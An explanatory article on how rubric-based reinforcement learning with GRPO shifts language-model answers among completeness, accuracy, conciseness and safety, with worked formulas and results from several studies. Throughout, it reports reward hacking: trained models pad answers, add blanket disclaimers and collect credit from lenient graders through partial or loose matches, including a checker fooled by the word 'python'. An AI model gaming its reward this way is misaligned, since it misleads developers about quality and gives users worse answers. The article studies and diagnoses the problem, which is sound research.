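# How reward optimisation trades factual accuracy, conciseness and other criteria in language models

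## What is rewarded, what is measured, and what counts as a trade-off

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it further to answer questions well. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scorer gives each one a rating, called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model so that highly rated answers become more likely.

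In mathematics and programming, the reward can depend simply on whether the answer matches a known solution or the program passes its tests. Most medical questions can't be checked this way. A good reply has to be accurate, cover everything that matters, leave out the rest and do no harm. Developers therefore write several criteria, have another model judge the reply against each one, and combine the judgements into a single reward.

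Training raises the overall reward, but scores on the separate criteria need not all rise with it. Some criteria are easier to satisfy than others, and they may leave out qualities that readers want. Researchers use the term reward hacking when a model's reward rises while its answers move away from the quality its designers intended. Whether a particular case is reward hacking or a fair trade-off between two desirable qualities depends on what is rewarded and how evaluators measure the result.

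### One training step

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set the standard form for training on several criteria. They had a strong language model write a rubric, or list of weighted criteria, for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, using a reference answer as guidance. A label sets each criterion's weight: 1.0 for essential points, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are mistakes to avoid.

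Suppose the prompt is "How much paracetamol can an adult take for a fever, and how soon does it work?" An invented rubric of the same form might look like this:

| | Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives a dose of 500 mg to 1 g every four to six hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| 2 | Gives the limit of 4 g in 24 hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| 3 | Explains that the drug takes up to an hour to work | Important | 0.7 |
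| 4 | Avoids advising a second product that contains paracetamol | Pitfall | 0.9 |

An answer satisfies the first three criteria by containing something (presence-based) and criterion 4 by leaving something out (absence-based).

The step begins when the policy, as researchers call the model under training, writes several answers to the prompt. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16, with enough randomness that the answers differed. A second model, the training grader, then reads each answer and decides for every criterion whether the answer meets it. Next, an aggregation rule turns these verdicts into one reward. The usual rule is a weighted sum, divided by the total weight so that prompts with long and short rubrics are comparable:

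$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, *k* the number of criteria and *w<sub>j</sub>* the weight of criterion *j*. The verdict *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. The answer "500 mg to 1 g every four to six hours; it takes up to an hour to work" meets criteria 1, 3 and 4 but omits the daily limit, so its reward is (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 3.6, or 0.72.

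The last part of the step is the update. The common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each answer with the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{s}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward of answer *i*, *r̄* is the group's average reward and *s* is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, *A<sub>i</sub>*, is the answer's advantage. GRPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. It also limits the size of each change and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. With four answers to the paracetamol question, the numbers come out as follows:

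| Answer | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose and time to work | 1, 3, 4 | 0.72 | +0.35 |
| Dose, daily limit and time to work | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | +1.37 |
| Dose only | 1, 4 | 0.53 | −0.35 |
| "Ask a pharmacist" | 4 | 0.25 | −1.37 |

Every token (word or part of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage. If the second answer had also claimed that paracetamol kills the virus behind the fever, its reward would still have been 1.00, because no criterion checks for that error. The update would then have made the false sentence more likely, along with the true ones.

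GRPO also learns only from differences in reward within a group, so when all answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. This is common late in training. *OPD Before RL* (2026) examined one run in which all eight answers earned full rubric credit in 41.2% of prompt groups at step 600. In such groups, only another reward term, such as a length penalty, can still separate the answers.

Real rubrics have the same gap as the invented one. Gunjal and colleagues show a sample rubric with seven criteria for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. Six check for content such as the formula, the dose and the reason for correcting only part of the deficit. The seventh is a pitfall, but the mistake it describes is failing to mention the risk of overcorrection, so it also checks for content. A false statement unrelated to these seven points would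 not lower the score. When the team removed pitfall criteria from the rubrics in a separate test, the trained model's score did not change (37.2% either way). They suggest that good negative criteria are hard to generate because the writer has to foresee how a model will go wrong.

Besides the weighted sum, they tried a rule they call implicit aggregation, in which the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. This variant did best overall. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, it beat training on marks given without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms. The weighted sum shows which criterion produced the score, but it lets points on one criterion make up for a miss on another and leaves out whatever the rubric omits. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that after this kind of training for clinical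 consultation, coverage rose by five points and appropriateness fell by twenty-eight.

### What the criteria mean

Coverage is the weighted share of a rubric's criteria that an answer satisfies, so it is only as good a measure as the rubric. The five qualities below don't depend on whether a rubric lists them. Their definitions largely follow the rating scales in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), except that factual precision is a share here, not a count. The examples start from the best of the four answers: "Take 500 mg to 1 g every four to six hours, and no more than 4 g in 24 hours. It takes up to an hour to work."

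| Quality | Meaning | A change that moves it and leaves the others roughly where they were |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The answer covers every relevant aspect of the question | Delete the sentence on how soon the drug works |
| Factual precision | The share of the answer's claims that are correct | Change "an hour" to "ten minutes": three claims in four are now correct |
| Conciseness | The absence of unnecessary content | Add a sentence that repeats the dose |
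| Relevance | The answer stays with the question | Swap that repetition for a true sentence, equally long, on the drug's history |
| Safety | No harmful guidance, and the warnings that the case calls for | Give an equally brief, true and complete reply to someone who asks for a fatal dose |

Conciseness differs from shortness. Adding the daily limit to an answer that lacks it makes the answer longer but no less concise. Relevance and conciseness are harder to separate, because a digression usually reduces both. Mahmoud and colleagues mention padding in their rating scales for both, so when both scores fall, part of the drop may come from judges counting the same fault twice.

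Factual accuracy needs the most care, since the share of claims that are correct and the number of errors can give different results. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their judges to count errors: an answer with none earns 7, one or two errors earn 5, three or four earn 3, and five or more earn 1. If one answer makes 10 claims, one of them false, and another makes 50 claims, five of them false, both have a factual precision of 90%, but the first is rated 5 and the second 1. A patient who might act on any of the false claims has reason to prefer the count, while someone who wants to know how far to trust a typical sentence will prefer the share. Neither measures the level of detail, meaning the number of correct claims, which is 9 in the short answer and 45 in the long one.

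### History: weights and length in 2023

Before rubrics, developers mostly trained on human preferences. People compared pairs of answers, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the policy was trained against its single score. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) replaced that score with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, weighted 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. The policy was a small model that answered questions from supplied passages. When the team lowered the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 and kept the other two fixed, answers grew 46% longer. The share of clauses without relevance errors fell from 63.7% to 42.5%, while the share of sentences without factual errors rose from 76% to 86%, and completeness rose too. Longer answers were more accurate here because the model copied more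 from the supplied passages, which a model answering from memory cannot do.

The same year, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined how much of the gain from preference training came from longer answers. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the increase in reward remained on WebGPT, a set of long-form questions. On a set of conversations 27% remained, and on technical questions, where answers were already close to the length limit, 53% did. They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat its starting point in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for standard training. Language models simulated the human judges in those comparisons and may favour long answers, so the result casts as much doubt on the evaluation as on the training.

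Language models that grade against rubrics have since taken over much of this work. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports of several production models, including Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, though the reports often document the practice only partly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is more explicit. For tasks that are hard to check, its developers replaced reward models that output only a score with rubrics and a grader that reasons in words before scoring. The grader is the policy itself, which they train to judge as well as to answer. GRPO has also replaced an older algorithm, PPO, in many of these systems. It uses the group's average reward instead of the second large network that PPO needs to estimate the expected reward.

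### Three explanations for a falling score

Suppose a base model, meaning the policy before training, has 60% completeness and 95% factual precision. After training, completeness is 75% and precision is 80%. Precision has fallen by 15 points, but we cannot tell why from these four numbers.

The fall may be a real trade-off. The Pareto front is the set of results in which no criterion can improve without a loss on another. If both models lie on it, the extra completeness was not possible with a smaller fall, and whether it was worth the loss depends on the reader. The fuller answer may suit a clinician who will check each claim but not a frightened patient. The three models that Wu and colleagues trained with different relevance weights behave like points on such a front. Each step towards longer answers improved factuality and completeness but worsened relevance, so none of the three was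 best on every score.

The fall may also be avoidable. Suppose that another training method, starting from the same base model, reaches 80% completeness and 85% precision. The model with 75% and 80% then lies inside the front, and its developers gave up accuracy unnecessarily. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case, in which adding a precision term to a coverage reward gave similar coverage from shorter answers with substantially better precision. On one medical test set, the added term raised the share of comparisons that the trained model won against its own base model from 10.6% to 68.0%, so most of the loss under the plain coverage reward was evidently avoidable.

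One better model is enough to prove that a loss was avoidable, but no single result can prove that a trade-off is real, because the true front is unknown and researchers can only point to the best results they have. A claim that two criteria conflict should therefore be read as a claim about the methods tried so far.

Finally, an apparent change may come only from how the score is calculated. HealthBench rubrics include points for good content and penalties for bad content. If an answer earns *p* of *P* possible points and incurs *n* of *N* possible penalty points, its original score is (*p* − *n*) / *P*. Mahmoud and colleagues also computed a version that gives credit for each penalty avoided, (*p* + *N* − *n*) / (*P* + *N*). The same base-model answers score 0.212 by the original formula and 0.474 by the second. Both formulas rank the training checkpoints in the same order, but the relative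 gain from training is 45% by the original formula and 14% by the second.

A change of grader can make an improvement look like a loss. Lan (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, trained a four-billion-parameter model against graders of several sizes. The version trained with the smallest grader scored 0.85 according to that grader, and the version trained with the largest scored 0.69 according to its own. When the largest grader scored both, the order reversed, with 0.63 for the first version and 0.69 for the second.

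## What training on a coverage rubric does to each score

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, whose rating scales supplied most of the definitions above, measured how training on rubric coverage changes each quality separately. After training on medical rubrics, their model covered more of what a question called for. It also made more factual errors, padded its answers heavily and strayed further from the question. Graders that did not see the rubrics rated its answers lower overall than the base model's.

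### The experiment

The team started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba that already follows instructions. The prompts and rubrics came from a public dataset introduced in *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Language models wrote all the rubrics. The team trained one copy on 12,519 medical prompts and another on 19,806 science prompts. Each copy made five passes through its data with GRPO, writing 16 answers to each prompt. Coverage was the only reward.

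If the training grader gives credit for criteria that an answer does not meet, the policy learns to collect that credit, which would have made the result harder to interpret. To limit this problem, the team used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as the training grader. Its verdicts matched the majority view of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 92% of criteria. Those three models formed the panel of reference graders and took no part in training. The team also trained copies with a weaker grader, and those copies' ratings fell further.

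The panel compared the trained model with the base model on 500 medical prompts in two ways. In one, the graders checked both answers against the rubric. In the other, they saw only the question and the two answers, in both orders to cancel any preference for whichever came first. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, then gave an overall mark, which did not have to be the average of the five. They were instructed to count false claims and to place a short, accurate answer above a long list with several mistakes. This rule puts long answers at a disadvantage in the overall mark, though many patients would agree with it.

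### The ratings without the rubric

These are the mean ratings for the medical run. The changes come from unrounded means.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

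On the completeness scale, 4 means an answer covers about half of the relevant topics and 7 means it covers all of them, so the gain is substantial. On factual correctness, the typical answer fell from the level for one or two errors to halfway towards the level for three or four errors. On the conciseness scale, 4 means some unnecessary content and 1 means extreme padding. This score changed most, falling from well above 4 to well below it as the model's answers nearly tripled in length.

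Completeness rose under all three graders, while factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and the overall mark fell, but the graders differed on the size of the changes. Completeness rose by 0.58 and factual correctness fell by 1.11 in Gemini 3 Pro's grading, compared with 1.27 and 0.55 in Claude Opus 4.6's. The estimates for conciseness were much closer, ranging from −2.77 to −3.13. The direction of the changes is therefore more certain than their size, except for conciseness, where both are fairly clear.

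Ryu and colleagues later trained the same model on the same medical data with a different training grader. Conciseness fell from 5.58 to 1.14 and factual correctness from 4.90 to 3.77. In one sample answer about coughs and allergies, the trained model writes a polite closing and then starts the answer again several times.

### Why the verdict depends on the rubric

The panel preferred the trained model on 429 of the 500 prompts (85.8%) when judging with the rubric, but preferred the base model on 392 (78.4%) when judging without it.

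Mahmoud and colleagues also cross-tabulated the two verdicts, and here the denominator is smaller because they left out every prompt on which either verdict was a tie. When two of the three graders were enough to name a winner, 432 prompts remained:

| | Without the rubric, base model wins | Without the rubric, trained model wins |
|---|---|---|
| **With the rubric, base model wins** | 51 | 8 |
| **With the rubric, trained model wins** | 304 | 69 |

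The verdicts with and without the rubric agree on only 120 of the 432 prompts (27.8%). On 304 prompts (70.4%), the trained model wins with the rubric and loses without it. The opposite happens on 8. If random grading error had caused the disagreements, they would have run in both directions about equally often. When all three graders had to agree, 255 prompts remained, and 195 of these (76.5%) showed the same reversal. Even if every tie counted against the pattern, the 304 prompts would make up 61% of the full 500.

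The same three models judged the same answers with and without the rubric, so the reversal must come from what they had to judge. A grader with the rubric counts how many of the listed points an answer satisfies, and the trained model satisfies more of them. Without the rubric, the grader also weighs whatever the list omits, such as a false sentence on a side issue or a third repetition of the same advice. Mistakes by the training grader cannot explain the reversal, because the stronger panel confirmed that the trained model had improved on the rubric but still rated its answers worse when judging without it.

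### Where the reward came from

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the mix of criteria is responsible. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, about 26 per prompt, by what each one checks. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the total weight, absence-based criteria carried 8.6%, and 1.1% fitted neither. After training, satisfaction was 14.9 points higher on the presence-based criteria and 2.0 points lower on the absence-based ones.

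| Category | Example of what a criterion requires | Weight | Base | Trained | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic mention | Discusses treatment options | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +23.4 |
| List of items | Lists at least three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +18.1 |
| Specific assertion | States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +12.5 |
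| Safety disclaimer | Advises the user to see a healthcare provider | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +34.9 |
| Style and communication | Uses language that a layperson can follow | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +5.7 |
| **All presence-based** | | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** | **+14.9** |
| Verified correctness | Contains no medically incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +2.9 |
| Constraint | Does not invent eligibility criteria | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −6.3 |
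| **All absence-based** | | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** | **−2.0** |

The total score rose by 13.5 points. Multiplying each category's change by its weight shows that specific assertions contributed about 6.2 of those points, lists 3.2 and safety disclaimers 2.9, while the fall on constraints subtracted only 0.3. A policy that added disclaimers and broke more constraints therefore still scored much higher overall, so there was little incentive to correct this behaviour during training.

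Satisfaction of the safety-disclaimer criteria more than doubled, the largest gain in any category, but the safety rating fell from 5.76 to 5.61. Advice to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer and takes one sentence, so a model can learn to add it everywhere. The safety rating also depends on whether the rest of the answer contains harmful guidance, which a disclaimer does not remove.

Satisfaction of the verified correctness criteria rose by 2.9 points, even though the rating for factual correctness fell. Pass-or-fail scoring of these criteria may explain the difference. The base model already failed almost two thirds of them by weight. Once an answer has failed a criterion, further errors do not lower its score on that criterion, but they do lower its rating on the 1-to-7 scale.

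A sample rubric from the dataset shows the imbalance. A patient whose cast was recently removed after ankle surgery asks why their foot turns red when they put it on the floor. The rubric has 30 criteria worth 228 points, and none of them limits the length of the response. Only one criterion, worth 8 points, is purely about what to avoid, which is advice that conflicts with the patient's post-surgical instructions or plays down worsening symptoms. Four criteria, worth 38 points, reward some version of the explanation that gravity makes blood pool in the foot, and one of these requires the exact term "dependent rubor". Another 18 points go to disclaimers, including one that must contain the sentence "I am an AI assistant", and 16 go to a numbered list with bold headings and a section called "What to Expect Next".

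Some of this follows from how Li and colleagues built the dataset. They had several language models draft criteria. They told the model that merged the drafts to combine only criteria that meant exactly the same thing, so near-duplicates remained. A later step compared two strong answers and added stricter criteria for whatever distinguished one from the other.

They also deliberately left out penalties (negative criteria). A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, scored 63.2 on HealthBench when trained with negative criteria and 66.2 when trained without them. They attributed the lower score to the training grader, which judged negative criteria poorly. That is a sensible reason to drop them, but HealthBench itself mostly rewards content, so a designer who chooses rubrics by HealthBench score may end up with rubrics that reward content even more.

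Even with a better grader, absence-based criteria would still be harder to write, because nobody can list every false or needless thing an answer might contain. Gunjal and colleagues suggested that their pitfall criteria were harder to write.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this limit in *When Rubrics Fail*. They took answers to questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks and added one error to each without consulting the rubric. Clinicians reviewed a sample and judged in 80.3% of reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care. Yet the rubric scores often stayed the same, particularly when the rubric's author could not have foreseen the error. In the paper's opening illustration, an answer that recommends a hundred times the safe dose scores almost the same as the correct one.

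Presence-based criteria still partly protect accuracy. An answer that gives the wrong dose fails a criterion that requires the right one, and specific assertions like this make up half of the weight in the medical rubrics. Separately, Farrow and colleagues scored 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers against rubrics of the RubricHub type, in which 79% of criteria concerned specific facts. When they removed the fact-checking criteria, the share of difficult pairs with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. However, such criteria cover only the facts they name, and longer answers contain more claims that no criterion mentions.

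### Smaller shifts on HealthBench and in science

The medical model also answered prompts from HealthBench, which it had not seen in training. Presence-based criteria carry 76.1% of the weight there and absence-based ones 22.5%. The ratings without the rubric moved mostly in the same directions, but less far:

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change on HealthBench | Change on RubricHub prompts |
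|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.60 | 5.44 | +0.84 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.78 | 4.36 | −0.42 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.42 | 4.04 | −1.38 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.82 | 5.56 | −0.27 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.11 | 5.14 | +0.03 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.64 | 4.41 | −0.24 | −1.02 |

The reversal was weaker too. On 237 of the 718 prompts without a tie (33.0%), the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it. The opposite happened on 61. Satisfaction rose by 8.7 points on presence-based criteria and fell by 0.3 on absence-based ones.

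Mahmoud and colleagues call these smaller effects consistent with the more balanced rubrics. That is plausible for the comparison made with the rubric, since a rubric with more penalties penalises a padded or careless answer more. The smaller drop in the ratings needs another explanation, because the graders did not see the HealthBench rubrics and the model never trained on them. The prompts may be part of it, since answers grew to 1.7 times their original length on HealthBench, against 2.8 times on the RubricHub prompts. So the HealthBench result shows that the damage carries over to new questions, but not whether training on balanced rubrics would have prevented it.

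A rising benchmark score can be misleading. The model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained raised its overall HealthBench score from 0.212 to 0.308, while its overall rating without the rubric fell. Li and colleagues concluded that their own model had improved in a balanced way because its HealthBench scores for accuracy, completeness and communication rose together. Their model may well have improved in every respect, but those scores also come from rubric criteria, so they cannot establish that it did.

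The overall rating fell less in science (0.31) than in medicine (0.95). Both figures appear to come from GPT-5.4 alone, which would explain why the medicine figure differs from the panel's 1.02. The trained science model won 37.6% of comparisons with its base model. It still won on completeness and lost on the other four qualities, and its answers became only 1.6 times as long.

The choice of grader matters a great deal here. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar experiment with another small model, Qwen3-4B, trained three times in each of four fields. Two graders without the rubric compared the trained and untrained models, and these are the shares of pairs in which each preferred the untrained one:

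| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

By both graders' scores, rubric training made medical answers worse and writing better, but their results for science were nearly opposite. A science result from a single grader is therefore weak evidence, and the medical pattern should not be taken as a general effect of rubric training. In creative or business writing, users may want fuller, more elaborate answers, or at least both graders may score such answers higher.

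### How strong the case for the proposed cause is

Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence for the cause as correlational. As training went on, the model met more presence-based criteria, wrote longer answers and made more false claims. They did not train a second model on rubrics with a different mix of criteria and everything else unchanged, which would have isolated the effect of the mix.

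They also trained each configuration only once, so their confidence intervals reflect the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs. Other teams' results make it unlikely that the medical decline was due to chance, but the small changes remain uncertain. Safety fell by 0.15 on one set of prompts and rose by 0.03 on the other, which suggests no clear change.

Ryu and colleagues came closer to testing this directly. They had a language model raise the weights of the absence-based criteria and trained again. The new model won 8.5% of medical comparisons with its base model, against 3.1% with the original weights. (The 10.6% mentioned earlier is for a variant that adds criteria during training.) If low weight were the main problem, the win rate should have recovered more, though this depends on how much the weights rose. Heavier weights also don't penalise errors that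 no criterion mentions. The result therefore fits better with rubrics that lack necessary criteria than with rubrics that underweight the ones they have.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the harm instead to the weighted sum, which lets points gained on one criterion make up for points lost on another. In that experiment, a reward that gave credit only when whole groups of criteria were met together recovered a third of the lost appropriateness without any change to the wording of the criteria, so the mix of criteria cannot be the only cause.

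## How much of the gain is grader error

Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model. Developers often choose cheap graders because the grader has to check every answer at every training step. As training went on, the copies trained with GPT-4o-mini earned a growing share of their new credit for criteria that stronger graders marked as unmet.

Wrong credit of this kind is a separate problem from an omission in the rubric. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an omission in which an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and gets full marks because the rubric checks only the name. A better grader would give the same marks. The grader would be at fault if the answer had named Lyon and still passed.

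Mahmoud and colleagues separated grader error from omissions by changing one thing at a time. To find grader error, they had the panel of reference graders mark the same answers as the training grader, using the same rubric. They found omissions by comparing the panel's verdicts with and without the rubric, as described in the previous section.

### How accurate the training graders were

Before training, the team compared each grader's verdicts with the panel's majority view on the base model's answers to 1,000 prompts in each field. The percentages are shares of all verdicts.

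| Training grader | Field | Agrees with panel | Wrongly credits | Wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Because the base model meets few criteria, a large share of the credits it receives are wrong even at 83% agreement. Suppose an answer meets 29 of 100 medical criteria, roughly the base model's level. At these error rates, GPT-4o-mini would credit about 22 of the 29 and another 10 that the answer does not meet, so almost a third of its credits would be wrong before training began. For GPT-OSS-120B, the same calculation gives about 15%.

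### The exploitation rate

To see what training adds, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart on 300 test prompts per field. They first found the criteria that the training grader credited at the current checkpoint but not at the previous one. Among these, they picked out the criteria that all three panel members rejected. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credits that the whole panel rejects:

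$$\text{exploitation rate}(t)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,N_j(t)\,J_j(t)}{\sum_j w_j\,N_j(t)}$$

Here *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of criterion *j*, *N<sub>j</sub>*(*t*) is 1 if the criterion is newly credited at checkpoint *t*, and *J<sub>j</sub>*(*t*) is 1 if all three panel members reject it. An invented rubric with ten criteria shows how the calculation works:

| Criterion | Weight | Credited before | Credited now | Panel members who accept it | Counts as |
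|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Yes | Yes | 3 | Old credit |
| 2 | 10 | No | Yes | 3 | New |
| 3 | 8 | No | Yes | 0 | New and wrong |
| 4 | 8 | No | Yes | 1 | New |
| 5 | 6 | No | Yes | 0 | New and wrong |
| 6 | 6 | Yes | Yes | 0 | Old credit |
| 7 | 5 | No | No | 0 | No credit |
| 8 | 5 | Yes | No | 2 | Lost credit |
| 9 | 4 | No | Yes | 3 | New |
| 10 | 2 | No | No | 2 | No credit |

The new credits are criteria 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9, with a total weight of 36. The whole panel rejects criteria 3 and 5, which together weigh 14, so the rate is 14/36, or 39%. This count is cautious because it requires a unanimous panel. Two of the three members also reject criterion 4, and if a majority were enough, the rate would be 61%. Criterion 6 is also wrongly credited, but the calculation excludes it because that credit is old. The rate therefore describes what the policy is currently learning, not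 how much of its total reward is undeserved.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Some increase might occur without exploitation, because a policy tends to meet the easier criteria first, leaving those that are harder to meet properly. But that should also have raised the rate under GPT-OSS-120B.

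Larger policies did not help. When the team repeated the medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, although the larger models earned higher rewards from the panel.

The early gains were partly real. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the training grader's reward kept rising. HealthBench shows a similar pattern. These scores come from GPT-4.1 on 1,000 prompts, so they differ slightly from the HealthBench figures given earlier:

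| Training grader | Step 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.214 | 0.255 | 0.293 | 0.282 | 0.280 | 0.277 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.214 | 0.266 | 0.303 | 0.317 | 0.313 | 0.316 |

The run with GPT-4o-mini peaks at step 200 and then loses about a fifth of its gain. The run with GPT-OSS-120B levels off after step 300 but keeps almost all of its gain.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a steeper decline with a newer policy, Qwen3-8B, also trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The reference grader was Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose tokens cost at least 20 times as much. On the harder HealthBench prompts, Sonnet's score for the policy peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% late in training, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%. In science, Sonnet's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. By then every science answer reached the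 length limit, and late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

A grader that was equally lenient throughout training could not explain these curves, because it would raise its own scores by a constant amount without making the other grader's scores fall. By the end of training, the errors were also almost all in one direction. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini marked 41.5% of the medical criteria as met when Sonnet did not, and the reverse happened for only 2.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues found a much more even split before training, though with different answers and reference graders.

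Yang, Guo and colleagues tried to make exploitation harder by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every step. Leaving out about half of the criteria raised the late reference score by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. This slowed the decline, but GPT-4o-mini still wrongly credited 37% of the medical criteria, compared with 40% with the full rubric.

### Three kinds of mistaken credit

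Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from their four main runs. GPT-5.4 read the graders' explanations for each case and described in a sentence why the training grader had made the mistake. The team grouped these descriptions into three types. The examples here are invented and use the paracetamol question:

| Type of mistake | Share | What the criterion requires | What the answer contains |
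|---|---|---|---|
| Credits a compound criterion that the answer only partly meets | 36.0% | Gives the daily limit and explains that exceeding it can damage the liver | The limit, with no mention of the liver |
| Treats implied content as stated | 34.6% | States that the drug takes up to an hour to work | "Don't take another dose straight away" |
| Accepts a loose match in topic or concept | 29.4% | Gives the limit of 4 g in 24 hours | "Don't take more than the pack allows" |

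The most common mistake is giving credit to answers that meet only part of a criterion, although the grading instructions explicitly require them to meet every part. All three types of mistake reward answers that are vaguer or less complete than the rubric requires. A policy can therefore raise its score by mentioning many subjects without explaining any of them properly.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same. They also hardly changed during training or between fields. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes come from the task of checking rubrics rather than the weaknesses of a particular model. They may be right, but one language model diagnosed all the cases and another sorted them into the same few categories, which could make the graders look more alike than they are.

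Rubric writers can prevent some of these errors by splitting compound criteria in two, so that the grader cannot credit a requirement that is only half met. Yang, Zhang and colleagues require every criterion in their rubrics to check only one thing. Specifying exact values and wording also makes loose matches easier to spot.

### Why a grader's accuracy is a poor guide

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, found that the most accurate grader often doesn't produce the best policy, although it should if wrong credits cause the damage. They trained Qwen3 models with different graders on HealthBench and on PRBench, a set of legal and financial tasks, and had three frontier models score the results. They measured each grader's agreement with those models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a grader gives wrong credits or misses deserved ones.

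On the hard HealthBench prompts, Gemma 4 31B had a grading F1 of 0.83 and Gemma 4 26B had 0.76, but eight-billion-parameter policies trained with either grader scored 0.34. Qwen3-8B also had an F1 of about 0.76, but training it on its own grades lowered its score. A grader's cost predicted the policy's score no better than its F1 did. Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45 per 1,000 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three frontier graders, cost $133.20. Averaged over all the tasks, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B came within about one point of the best result. Very weak graders did harm the policies, so grader accuracy still matters up to a point.

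In GRPO, if a grader wrongly credits the same criterion in every answer of a group, the advantages don't change. An error does more harm when it favours some answers in the group for a feature that the policy can learn to produce.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, draw the same conclusion from 58 studies, most of them on mathematics or code. Two of the experiments they review show how much more harm grading errors can do when a model can learn to cause them. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions. Their model could not learn to cause these random errors, and it still reached 72.0% accuracy, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Egashira and colleagues used a checker for arithmetic tasks that accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", which a model can easily learn to write, and accuracy fell from 85.6% in a clean run to 0.6%.

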